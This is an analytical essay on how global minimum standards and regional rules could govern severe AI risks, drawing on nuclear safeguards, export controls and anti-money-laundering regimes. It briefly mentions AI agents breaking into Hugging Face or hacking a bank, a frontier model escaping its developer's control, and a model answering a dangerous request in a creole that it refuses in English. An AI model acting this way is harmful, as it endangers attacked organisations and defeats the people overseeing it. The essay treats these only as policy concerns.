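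Small developers may also be unable to benefit from some of the measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues, a small group's costs will fall more slowly than the table suggests, and a cap on large runs would slow the discovery of better methods. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below a frontier run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers under a lasting compute limit might learn to make better use of small runs.

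Ho's best guess, in Epoch's newsletter, is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Across that range, a tenfold fall could take from seven months to more than three years. With that much uncertainty, a legislature can't responsibly write a fixed schedule for lowering a threshold. It would have to review the threshold often, using tests of what smaller models can do.

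### Nonproliferation or adaptation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep terrorists indefinitely from getting models they could use for catastrophic attacks. Their plan, which Toner describes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models, and build in safeguards against misuse. The argument is that some people would carry out such attacks if they could, society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.

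Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts all of that but thinks indefinite nonproliferation would fail. Regulators can track the frontier by watching the largest training runs, but keeping a fixed capability from spreading is much harder because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

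She proposes instead treating the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments could help power companies and hospitals repair their networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

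The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also objects on political grounds that lasting nonproliferation would require governments to decide which models and research people may publish, and that governments would probably ask for more power with each new capability. Even then, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the policy. Kapoor and Narayanan note that tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that defenders learned to use these tools without any ban on them.

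Barnett agrees that thresholds become less effective over time but draws the opposite conclusion, and his is the best argument for acting early. If governments can't contain a dangerous model once it exists, he argues, they should prevent anyone from training it. His proposed regime would cap training compute, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. He thinks a halt would last no more than a few months without limits on research. To enforce those limits, governments would have to track researchers and interview them about their work, the kind of intrusion Toner fears. This is more feasible than it sounds because relatively few people can advance the frontier, at least until AI systems can do the research themselves.

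Much depends on whether defences can be ready before the capability spreads. Four to seven months may be enough for a large software company to fix its most serious flaws, but it is probably too short for a small hospital to replace its old equipment or for a government to develop a vaccine. The Firefox result weakens the case for adaptation because the fix showed the model where the flaw was. Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have been slow to invest in resilience.

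These are good reasons to lengthen the delay, and the two sides are closer on this than their titles suggest. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan think that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. They disagree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about controls meant to last indefinitely.

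### The case for open weights

Longer delays also postpone the benefits of open weights. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but relies on them for some of its safety research. Outside scientists can examine how an open model works and look for faults that its developer missed or chose not to publish. Companies can run the model without sending their data to anyone.

Price matters most to poorer countries. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A university or small bank that cannot afford $85 a run might be able to afford $1.19, although it would still need computers or a hosting company.

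Open weights also protect users from a foreign government's decisions. When the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers everywhere lost the model. No government could have switched off an open-weight model that customers had already downloaded. But the open-weight models GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek all come from Chinese companies, so a country that relies on them still depends on China for the next version.

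Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, telling The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't change its defences that fast. Both have a point, and whether open models help defenders more than attackers probably depends on the danger. Defenders need models that can find software flaws, but far fewer people need one that can design a pathogen. A ban on releasing the weights of all highly capable models would therefore deprive defenders of more useful tools than a rule aimed at specific dangerous capabilities would.

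### What a minimum could control

A global minimum standard would give regulators the most control when a dangerous capability first appears. Few companies can train a model beyond the current frontier, and they need enormous data centres. A compute threshold is a good way to find these training runs, and inspectors could then test the models and check that their weights were protected from theft before any copies spread. Later models with the same capability would need less compute, so the standard would also have to require capability tests before a developer publishes weights, however little compute the training took.

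The speed at which capabilities spread is harder to control. Developers could agree to withhold weights above a capability threshold for a year, but the delay would end once one capable developer released its weights early. Since Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, a global minimum standard that excluded China would do little to lengthen the current lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones. Even if China joined, the standard could not recall downloaded weights or keep a capability expensive to rebuild forever.

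Preparation depends less on universal agreement. A global minimum standard could require developers to share their test results with those who would have to respond, such as software companies and laboratories that make DNA. These organizations could then start preparing months before an open model had the same capabilities, whoever released it.

This division of labour suits misuse better than loss of control. Toner limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. If the first such machine escaped its developer's control, a delay of several months before anyone could copy it would help little. A minimum standard against loss of control would have to work while the model was still being trained or tested.

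## Do weak rules in one region undo strong rules elsewhere?

A model released in one country can help attackers in every other. A region can bind its own developers and foreign developers that want its customers, but other developers' models can still endanger it. Many people conclude that the world is only as safe as its weakest jurisdiction. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that weak rules also attract developers. He compares them to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. If enough developers sought out weak rules, avoiding safety rules would become a competitive advantage, and governments would be tempted to relax theirs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of such a race to the bottom in November, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework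 as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

### Five regions

A lax region is dangerous even if nobody moves there. Imagine five regions, each with a 10% chance per year of a catastrophic release, meaning that a developer publishes, loses or fails to control a model that then causes mass harm. If the five chances are independent, the chance of at least one such release in a year is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If every region cuts its chance to 1%, the total falls to:

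1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If four regions do so and the fifth stays at 10%, the total is:

1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.9) ≈ 13.5%

The region with the weakest rules limits how safe the world can get, but it doesn't undo the risk reduction achieved elsewhere. The fifth region nearly triples the risk that would otherwise remain and accounts for about 70% of the new total. The other four still achieve about three quarters of the reduction that all five could achieve together.

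These percentages are invented, and real regions are not equal. A country where nobody can train a frontier model adds almost nothing to the total, even if its rules are weak. But if the region outside the agreement hosted half of the world's frontier development, the total would be about 25%. Leaving the United States or China out of a global minimum would therefore weaken it far more than leaving out Brazil.

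Strict rules that delay a dangerous model in one region also delay its copies in a region with weak rules, so the chances of a dangerous model appearing in each region are not independent.

Relocation makes the result much worse. Let m be the share of frontier development that leaves the four strict regions for the fifth, and suppose that development carries the risk of whichever region hosts it. Then:

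total risk = 1 − 0.9^(1 + 4m) × 0.99^(4 − 4m)

The last column of the table assumes that the fifth region also relaxes its rules to attract developers, so that the 10% becomes 15%.

| Share that moves | Total risk if the fifth region stays at 10% | Total risk if it relaxes to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 18.3% |
| A quarter | 21.4% | 29.9% |
| Half | 28.6% | 39.8% |
| All | 41.0% | 55.6% |

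If every developer moves, the strict regions return to 41%, where they started. Marwala's race to the bottom can make things worse than having no strict rules, but only if many developers move and their new host also lowers its standards. How much to worry about weak jurisdictions therefore depends largely on whether developers move.

### What moves and what stays

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe three ways a company can respond to a burdensome rule. It can comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still serving the same customers. They consider evasion relatively rare, even among companies that sell digital products. Evasion is harder for a company that depends on large physical assets, which a government can seize.

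Companies do sometimes evade a region's rules by working elsewhere, though. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and Europeans could then search the results. A developer could similarly train a model outside Europe to avoid European copyright claims. Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether the AI Act could stop this.

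A frontier developer can move some parts of its business abroad more easily than others. It can register a new parent company or sign a contract with a foreign cloud provider fairly quickly. Data centres are harder to move because they need a large supply of electricity and good network connections, which a company can't take with it. Researchers can move, but many have families and other job offers to consider.

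A developer that moves to a region with weaker rules will find its customers the hardest thing to bring along. If it leaves Paris for Abu Dhabi but still sells its model in Europe, it remains subject to the AI Act, so it gains little by moving unless it gives up the European market. Moving helps more with rules that depend on where training takes place. It would also help a company that keeps its strongest model for internal use, because regulators abroad couldn't claim authority over that model on the basis of sales to customers there.

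A company can move a training run abroad by renting a data centre there. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* summarises a Financial Times report that the two companies have trained some of their latest models in rented data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. A cloud company would own the hardware, which would probably cost more than $2.5 billion.

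Weak rules in one region may already be undoing strong rules elsewhere on a large scale. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of the year China would get about 24% of its computing capacity through remote access to foreign data centres. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that three quarters of those data centres are in South-East Asia. The institute said this capacity is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely reveal who their customers are. Its estimate also predates the new American chip licences for the region.

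These companies went abroad because American export controls kept the best chips out of China, not to escape a safety law. The case therefore shows only that developers can move training when they have a strong enough reason.

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, relocated to Singapore in the summer of 2025, almost immediately after the US Treasury questioned a $75 million American investment in it, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). Less than six months later, it agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China barred the foreign investment and asked the companies to undo the deal. The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* describes this as a claim to control strategic technology developed in China, wherever the company is based.

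Singapore did not object when China blocked Manus's sale to Meta. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that a company's home government decides whether the company may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Manus cancelled the sale and resumed independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

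Moving its headquarters to Singapore did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. A government that wanted to stop developers from leaving to escape its safety rules could try the same thing. But China was protecting valuable technology, and it could put pressure on people and investors at home, which gave it more power over a company that had left than most governments have.

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape a safety law. This is only slightly reassuring, because such laws are new and fairly mild. A company has little reason to leave over a duty to publish a safety framework it already has, but a minimum standard that could stop a profitable release would give it a much stronger reason.

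### The threat of leaving

Companies can weaken a rule without moving, because a government that fears losing them, or fears that a rival country will overtake it, may soften the rule first. Lancieri and colleagues write that American technology companies used the innovation race to press California's governor to veto SB 1047 in 2024, and that European companies used international competition to make the AI Act friendlier to themselves. Legislators can't easily test warnings about companies leaving or rivals pulling ahead, and a company loses nothing if its warnings turn out to be wrong.

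Withholding a product is a more credible threat because the company loses sales by doing it. Apple and Meta both held back AI models from the European Union, citing its unpredictable regulation. But withholding a product doesn't evade the rule, because Europeans don't get the unregulated product. The exception is an open-weight model, which they can download anyway.

In the five-region example, suppose that nobody moves but two of the four strict regions give in to pressure and let their risk rise from 1% to 5%. The total becomes:

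1 − (0.99² × 0.95² × 0.9) ≈ 20.4%

This is almost as bad as losing a quarter of frontier development to the lax region. Lobbying could therefore do as much damage as relocation, and it would cost the companies much less.

Governments also compete for investment without being threatened. Lancieri and colleagues point to Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and then had more reason to please them, while Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched some of its incentives. Malaysia faces a similar temptation because it hopes local workers will fill up to 90% of the jobs its new data centres create. A country that asked difficult questions about training runs might lose the contract to a neighbour.

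### Rules outside the three main powers

The law closest to a rule on dangerous capabilities is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and monitor it for safety incidents. The Act describes risk in general terms and does not single out weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

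Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, which should cooperate, but it sets no fines. The Act's principles mention crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Japan addresses severe risks through voluntary measures instead. Its AI Safety Institute publishes guidance on testing models, and the code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted under Japan's presidency in 2023 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication.

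Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is stricter in form. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to people, public interests and national security, and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. National security is broad enough to include an attack on a power grid, but the law has no separate test for dangerous capabilities. It suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a frontier model still in training.

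The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has only a voluntary guide. The six risks in its 2025 supplement on generative AI include disinformation, fraud, leaks of private data and bias. The list also includes malicious use, which could cover some cybercrime, but it omits mass-casualty weapons and loss of control. The guide mostly addresses organisations that build or use AI products, but the region matters to frontier AI in large part because foreign developers train models in its data centres. A Chinese company could follow every recommendation for its chatbot and still train a dangerous model in Johor.

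The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in 2024, is mainly a plan for development. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examined 327 AI policy documents from the African Union, ASEAN, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the G20, dating from 2015 to 2024. All four organisations had the same ten priorities, such as the digital economy, education, gender equality and climate policy. None of the ten concerned severe risks from AI. This suggests that the dangers of weapons and loss of control had little influence on the organisations' plans, although the documents may still have mentioned them.

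Such gaps in African rules on severe risks add little to the world's total risk, because no African company is close to training a frontier model. Gaps in the Gulf states' rules matter more, because these states have cheap energy, a great deal of capital and large data centre projects, including a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. They have relied mainly on strategies and ethical principles instead of binding duties for frontier models.

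Alliances have had more effect in the United Arab Emirates than domestic law. In 2024 the American government made G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. The Decoder reports that this was a condition of continued supplies of Nvidia chips and a $1.5 billion Microsoft investment. The government could presumably have asked for safety tests as well. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi laboratory behind the Falcon models, both signed the voluntary Seoul commitments on severe risks.

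At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, the Emirati minister Noura Al Kaabi spoke about languages, heritage and education, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). WAM, the state news agency, may have left out other parts of her remarks.

### What importing states can demand

Most countries will never train a frontier model but will buy access to one. At the same summit, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have an "off button" to cut access to a developer's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that it should be a condition of sale. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that she also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados.

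Such a condition is technically feasible for a model that runs on its developer's servers. The contract could require the developer to close Barbadian accounts, or disable a particular agent, within an hour of an order. Anthropic already favours something similar. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models* reports that, in an October letter to California's governor, the company opposed switches that would shut down a whole system and preferred to stop a single agent or end one client's access.

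OpenAI told the governor that no universal stop button exists, because an emergency might require a company to halt training, isolate an agent or withdraw its network access. The Russian-language report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) notes that OpenAI also wrote in its letter that a developer can't always disable copies of an open-weight model running on someone else's computers.

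The larger problem is that a purchase contract controls only what the buyer bought. An agent that attacks a Barbadian bank could be running in another country for a customer who has never dealt with Barbados. Switching off the government's access would not stop the attack, and might disable a tool the bank's defenders were using. Mottley's liability proposal fits this case better, but Barbados would still have to win a judgment and collect the money from a company with few or no assets on the island.

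A larger group of countries has more influence over developers because it controls access to a larger market. In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed making market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a statement on AI safety, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A developer could easily do without customers in Barbados. It would be more reluctant to lose the whole Caribbean, Africa and South-East Asia, and would probably agree to easy conditions, such as sharing the results of tests it had already done. This modest version of the Brussels effect depends on the countries continuing to act as a group.

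Price will make it difficult for governments to attach conditions to the sale of models. Christian Guntur Lebang of the Jakarta think tank Lab45 says in The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) that developers in Indonesia consider Anthropic's Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one". The cheapest is often a Chinese open-weight model. When someone downloads it for free, there is no sale to which a government could attach a condition.

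Buyers also need people who can check whether a seller has kept its promises and respond when something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them must have no team. A government without one might not notice an attack in time to use its off button. Guterres has proposed a fund to build such capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the summit's declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

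The exporting country may also cut off access first. In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, and importing governments had no say in the decision. A shut-off clause would let Barbados refuse a model but would not give it a right to keep using one.

States that host data centres have more direct leverage. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American chips since July 2025. It could also require data centres to report very large training runs, or to refuse tenants that have not tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Either rule would affect even developers that sell nothing in Malaysia. But a host acting alone would risk losing business, as Ireland would have if it had raised its taxes. South-East Asian governments would therefore do better to adopt such rules together.

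### The case for variety

Supporters of regional rules doubt that uniformity is worth pursuing. In Diplomatic Courier, Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argues that global talks have produced principles but few enforceable rules, while regional bodies can build trust, reduce companies' compliance costs and account for local markets. Turobov and colleagues argue that different institutions can achieve similar results. For example, the European Union uses legal duties to reduce bias, while ASEAN relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. Turobov and colleagues add that rules written for formal companies do little for ASEAN's 117 million informal workers.

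This argument is persuasive for most of AI policy. It also has some force for severe risks, because developers test their models less in some languages than in others. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in Barbados that models perform much worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in a creole, a tester in Bridgetown is more likely to discover this than one in London.

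Variety might also protect the world from a single bad rule. If every region adopted the same flawed test for biological weapons, dangerous models would pass it everywhere. Suppose that any rule has an 80% chance of working, which cuts a region's yearly risk to 1%, and a 20% chance of failing, which leaves it at 10%. With one rule for all five regions, the overall chance of a catastrophic release is:

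0.8 × 4.9% + 0.2 × 41% ≈ 12.1%

If each region writes its own rule, and the rules succeed or fail independently, each region's average risk is 2.8%, and the total is:

1 − 0.972⁵ ≈ 13.2%

Having different rules in each of the five regions slightly raises the risk here. All five sets of rules are very unlikely to fail at once, but this helps little when one release can harm everyone. An investor who spreads money across five companies loses only part of it if one fails, whereas all five regions would share the consequences of a catastrophe. The argument for diversification is much stronger for harms that stay local, such as those from biased hiring software.

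Variety in rules does let regions learn from each other. If one region's evaluators catch a dangerous model that another region's tests passed, the second region can change its tests before anyone gets hurt. But regions have to share their results, and they learn slowly compared with the pace of new models. They can also learn this way under a shared minimum standard, because some regions will demand more than the minimum. For example, European regulators will see safety evidence on models that fall below the American states' compute threshold. If that evidence reveals serious dangers, the states will have a good reason to lower the threshold.

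## What happened when other global security rules had regional versions?

Governments have combined global minimums with regional rules for decades, mostly to control nuclear material, sensitive exports and illicit finance. Some of these minimums held and others weakened. The outcome depended more on whether outsiders could check compliance and whether powerful states had to comply than on how much the regions differed.

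### Euratom and the second inspectorate

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It requires all members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA does this through safeguards, which combine bookkeeping, seals, cameras and inspections. Western Europe already had a similar system under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which had inspected its members' plants for more than a decade.

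Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the NPT in 1969 but would not ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA, according to *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, which Fischer, an IAEA official, wrote when the deal was new. Their ministers had apparently told the negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the safeguards itself, with the IAEA making only spot checks, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. The IAEA found no basis for this in the treaty and refused.

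The compromise is in the IAEA's *Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1973), usually called INFCIRC/193. Euratom kept its inspectors, and it collects the operators' reports and keeps the central accounts. The IAEA must make "independent measurements and observations" when it verifies Euratom's findings, but it must also take account of how effective Euratom's system is and avoid unnecessary duplication. When watching a Euratom inspection is enough, IAEA inspectors do not carry out their own. The agreement limits the number of days the IAEA normally spends at each plant, but the limit applies only while Euratom does its share of the inspecting.

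Fischer described this as a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. Euratom takes samples of material from a plant, and the IAEA measures duplicates of some of them, chosen at random. A thin layer can catch a lot. Suppose that one in 20 of Euratom's results were false and the IAEA rechecked 60 of them. The chance that it would miss every false result is about:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

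These numbers are invented, and the method works only if the choice is truly random and both inspectorates measure the same thing.

The two sides then argued for years about what they had signed. In December 1977 Svein Thorstensen, who ran the IAEA's Euratom section, briefed American officials in confidence, as recorded in a declassified memo by Shea (1978), *Briefings by Svein Thorstensen, Head of the Euratom Section*. Thorstensen said that Euratom still wanted spot checks and objected to the IAEA drawing its own conclusions, preferring to analyse the inspection data itself and pass on the results. He suspected some posturing, because the German parliament had heard the inspections described as spot checks. The Soviet Union, for its part, suspected that the Americans had secretly offered Euratom easier terms. This is only the IAEA's side, but it shows that a special arrangement for one region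 can worry the countries outside it.

Negotiators signed the agreement in April 1973. It did not take effect until February 1977, and in March 1979 the parties were still settling the detailed rules for important plants.

By then the IAEA had won the right to make its own checks, and the problem became wasted effort. *Safeguards in the European Union* (Thorstensen and Chitumbo) reports that the IAEA alone spent 650 person-days a year at one European fuel plant. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in Europe and Euratom probably took at least as many, although about 300 in total would have been enough. A joint review in 1991 found that safeguards required far more inspectors under these arrangements than outside Euratom, according to *How EURATOM Evaluates Five Years New Partnership Approach IAEA* (1997).

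In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to share instruments, laboratories and training, and to send one inspector for each task instead of two. The IAEA's effort in the countries concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200, although part of the drop came from the closure of two large plants. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told his board that partnership with Euratom was acceptable but delegating the IAEA's tasks to it was not.

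The global minimum therefore held, and Euratom added a second, denser set of checks. But the region got its special terms through bargaining power as well as competence. IAEA negotiators claimed that the terms rested solely on technical and organisational grounds. Fischer calls this a "convenient fiction", because the IAEA needed West Germany to ratify the treaty. Japan then demanded nearly identical terms. The IAEA agreed on condition that Japan first build a national system as effective and independent as Euratom's. This was a good response because it turned a political favour into a standard that another country could meet.

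### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had the most advanced nuclear programmes in Latin America, and for two decades neither joined the NPT. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and vice versa. ABACC (2025) describes itself and Euratom as the world's two regional safeguards systems.

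An agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA followed in December 1991. It covers all the nuclear material in both countries, much like the standard agreement under the NPT, and the IAEA remains responsible for ensuring that international requirements are met. As in Europe, the IAEA must take the regional body's findings into account, which Marzo (2025) says made the agreement easier to approve. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the IAEA accepted the existing agreement as satisfying the treaty.

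The regional arrangement between Argentina and Brazil added inspection by a rival. Euratom's inspectors worked for a bloc of allies, while an Argentine inspector in Brazil had a strong reason to look carefully. The arrangement also brought both countries under global safeguards several years before they accepted the treaty.

Problems arose when the global minimum for nuclear safeguards rose. Ordinary safeguards are good at checking material that a state has declared but poor at finding what it hides, as Iraq showed. At the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, IAEA inspectors visited reactors at one end of a very large site. A high earthen bank hid much of the rest, where important parts of the weapons programme were under way. Fischer doubts that the inspectors would have learned much even if they had been more curious. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which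 gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material.

Neither Argentina nor Brazil signed the protocol. Brazil objected that it placed heavier burdens on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers were failing to disarm. Brazil also complained about the cost and argued that mutual inspection already offered more assurance than ordinary safeguards.

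The question became urgent when the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a body of exporting states that adopts common rules by consensus, wanted to make the protocol a condition for buying equipment to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Both processes can produce material for bombs. A draft quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) would have accepted, as an alternative, a regional arrangement that "operates to achieve the same objective". The Carnegie Endowment (2011) argued that ABACC could not achieve that objective and that the NSG should not treat it as a substitute.

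In June 2011, after seven years of debate, the NSG's 46 governments agreed on different wording. A buyer needs an Additional Protocol "or, pending this," suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which may include a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich argue in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* that this never made a regional arrangement equivalent to an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil's arrangement, ABACC, gives the IAEA no general right to visit undeclared sites. The suppliers were comfortable with it because the two countries already had the technology and a clean record under the arrangement, and Jonas and colleagues doubt that another region would automatically get the same treatment.

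Two of the three worked on nuclear policy for the American government, and Goorevich chaired the NSG's consultative group, so they had reason to defend the decision. Their reading still fits the text. However, "pending this" has no deadline, so a country can keep the temporary substitute indefinitely and still meet the condition.

The minimum held for declared material but not for hidden activities. Each year the IAEA concludes that declared material in both countries has stayed in peaceful use, but it can't conclude this about all their material. A protocol does not guarantee that broader conclusion. In 2024, 137 states had both a protocol and comprehensive safeguards, and the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them.

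### The exemption for India

The NSG began as a response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the group made comprehensive safeguards a general condition of nuclear supply to states that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear powers. Fischer notes that by the end of 1995 the condition affected only India, Israel and Pakistan. Every other likely buyer had already accepted such safeguards under a treaty.

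In September 2008 the NSG exempted India. The United States had pushed hard for this, with support from Russia, France and Britain, which all hoped to sell reactors or improve relations with India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until almost the end. Any one of them could have blocked the exemption, because the group works by consensus, but none was willing to do so alone.

In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian side and keep its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters of the exemption made a serious argument that India would never give up its weapons to join the NPT, so the realistic choice was between inspecting some of its reactors and inspecting hardly any. India also had a better record than Pakistan of keeping nuclear technology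 from others.

Critics replied that India got the main commercial benefit of the NPT without its main obligation. Its military reactors stayed outside safeguards, and imported fuel for the civilian ones left more domestic uranium available for weapons. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and didn't get one, but China went on to build more reactors there, claiming that an agreement from before it joined the NSG allowed this. American officials disputed the claim but could do little to stop the construction.

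The rule still applied to every other country, so the exception weakened it without ending it. But the group had shown that a country with a large enough market and a powerful enough supporter could get the terms changed, and it had done this for the country whose test had led to the group's creation.

### Wassenaar without consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military applications. Its *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011) describe the purpose as contributing to regional and international security and stability. The 42 members agree on common control lists, but each decides for itself which exports to license, and there are no inspectors. Any member, including Russia, can block a change to the lists. China is not a member.

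This became a serious obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia blocked many proposed additions while other members wanted to control quantum computers, advanced chip designs and new chipmaking tools. The existing lists stayed in force but fell behind the technology.

Like-minded members then acted outside the arrangement. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Britain, France, Canada and the United States adopted closely matching controls on quantum computers and other items in 2024, and the United States waived its new licence requirements for exports to countries with equivalent rules. The European Union added a shared list of such items to its own law in 2025.

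These governments kept the controls up to date, which Wassenaar could no longer do, but the resulting standard was less widely shared. The new controls began on different dates and differed in detail, and Wassenaar members outside the group had no duty to adopt them. To governments in neither group, the change also made export control look more like the policy of one camp. Nobody repealed Wassenaar's minimum, but that does little to control a fast-moving technology, because a list that no one can update becomes less useful every year.

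### One standard against money laundering

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations on money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction are not a treaty. FATF has about 40 members, but nine regional bodies extend the Recommendations to more than 200 countries and territories.

A regional body, such as the one for the Caribbean, sends experts from some of its members to assess another. They use the same method as FATF's own assessors, and grade the country separately on technical compliance, meaning whether it has the required laws and institutions, and on effectiveness, for instance whether the authorities actually confiscate criminal money. Neighbours might go easy on each other, so FATF can review the quality of the reports. FATF, not the regional body, then decides whether to put a country on its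 "grey list" for closer monitoring, or on the "black list" of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Listing hurts a country even though FATF can't fine anyone, because foreign banks and investors respond to it. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. Governments work hard to get off the list. Pakistan spent four years on it and had to complete 34 actions before FATF removed it in 2022.

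Regions can also raise the standard. In 2015 the European Union required its members to keep central registers of the people who really own companies. FATF revised its own rule in 2022 to require such a register or an equally effective alternative.

The weakness is that a government can pass a law in months to satisfy assessors and then barely enforce it. In its own 2022 review, FATF found that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations on paper, up from 36% in 2012. About half of the countries had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% of countries were effective in practice.

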